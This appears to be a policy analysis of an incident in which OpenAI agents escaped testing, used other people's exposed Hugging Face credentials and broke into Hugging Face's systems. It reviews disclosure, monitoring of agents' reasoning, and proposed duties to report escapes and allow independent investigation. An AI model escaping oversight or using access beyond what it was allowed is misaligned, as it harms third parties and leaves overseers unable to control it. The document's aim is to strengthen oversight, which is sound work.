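Optimists can say that the companies behaved fairly well once they knew. OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model, and in August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's account, says the run restarted on August 28. OpenAI let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts. Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits, call this an excellent precedent.

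Some of the changes are specific enough to check. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning in training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that policy, an alert like the one on June 27 might well have had a different outcome.

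But an outsider had already suffered a loss before most of this happened. OpenAI already had monitors of this kind for many of its training runs but hadn't used them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. That may be a little generous, since OpenAI had been improving its monitors with the benefit of hindsight. Even a much weaker system would have been better than none, but federal law did not require one.

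OpenAI's quick disclosure doesn't prove much either. By July 20, Hugging Face had published its account, reported the incident to law enforcement, and found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. OpenAI might have come forward anyway, but it had little choice. An escape that nobody outside the company had noticed would be a better test of voluntary disclosure, and OpenAI's agents had escaped in May without any public announcement. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often such escapes have happened at companies that kept quiet.

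Public pressure helped get OpenAI to disclose information that a law might have required. On July 24, Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner, who runs a security research center at Georgetown University, asking OpenAI to "share far more details". A week later, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity panel asked for a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. That is a decent result, but OpenAI could have refused the lawmakers' request.

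The case for binding rules also has a weakness, because most of the rules governments had proposed would have missed the attack. A license requirement for releasing models, for example, would not have covered a model that nobody planned to release. Punishing failed tests could also discourage testing. Companies run evaluations like ExploitGym to find out how dangerous their models are, and a developer that expects a fine whenever one goes wrong may run fewer of them. Wijk and colleagues admit a similar worry that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators next time, and say it influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

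On balance, the incidents support a narrow set of binding duties during development. Developers would have to monitor agents during training and testing, report escapes even when nobody gets hurt, and let someone independent investigate the serious ones. These duties would be a small burden on a frontier developer compared with OpenAI's pause in its own research. A month after the attack, OpenAI itself publicly asked California to strengthen its law, Fortune (2026) reported. Some legislators, oddly, have moved toward self-regulation. On September 4 Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, joined colleagues from New York and Illinois in calling on the companies to agree a safety pact among themselves, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

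### What nobody outside can judge

Several of the five questions have no public answer for the rules now in use. The cyber benchmark is classified and the August framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's research model would have counted as a covered frontier model, or whether any developer has changed a model because of a government test. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the attack, but did not say when or what it told them.

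Large developers must send California summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They submit these through a confidential channel described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This is one of the few US requirements that apply to a model before its release. If OpenAI filed such a summary in the spring, it might show whether anyone there had considered an escape. The public can't find out because the state's public-records law exempts these summaries.

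The largest gap is in the history of the attack. A rule would have had the best chance of preventing it in the month after May 26, when agents had reached the internet and used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials but had not yet broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to June 26 through July 13, and excluded its own response and planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues didn't see the company's technical report before publication and didn't check its claims. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations that trace such behavior back to the training that caused it and test whether the planned fixes would work, and thinks they could take weeks or months. Until someone investigates this attack that way, OpenAI's account is the only one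 covering the weeks when it could most easily have prevented the attack.
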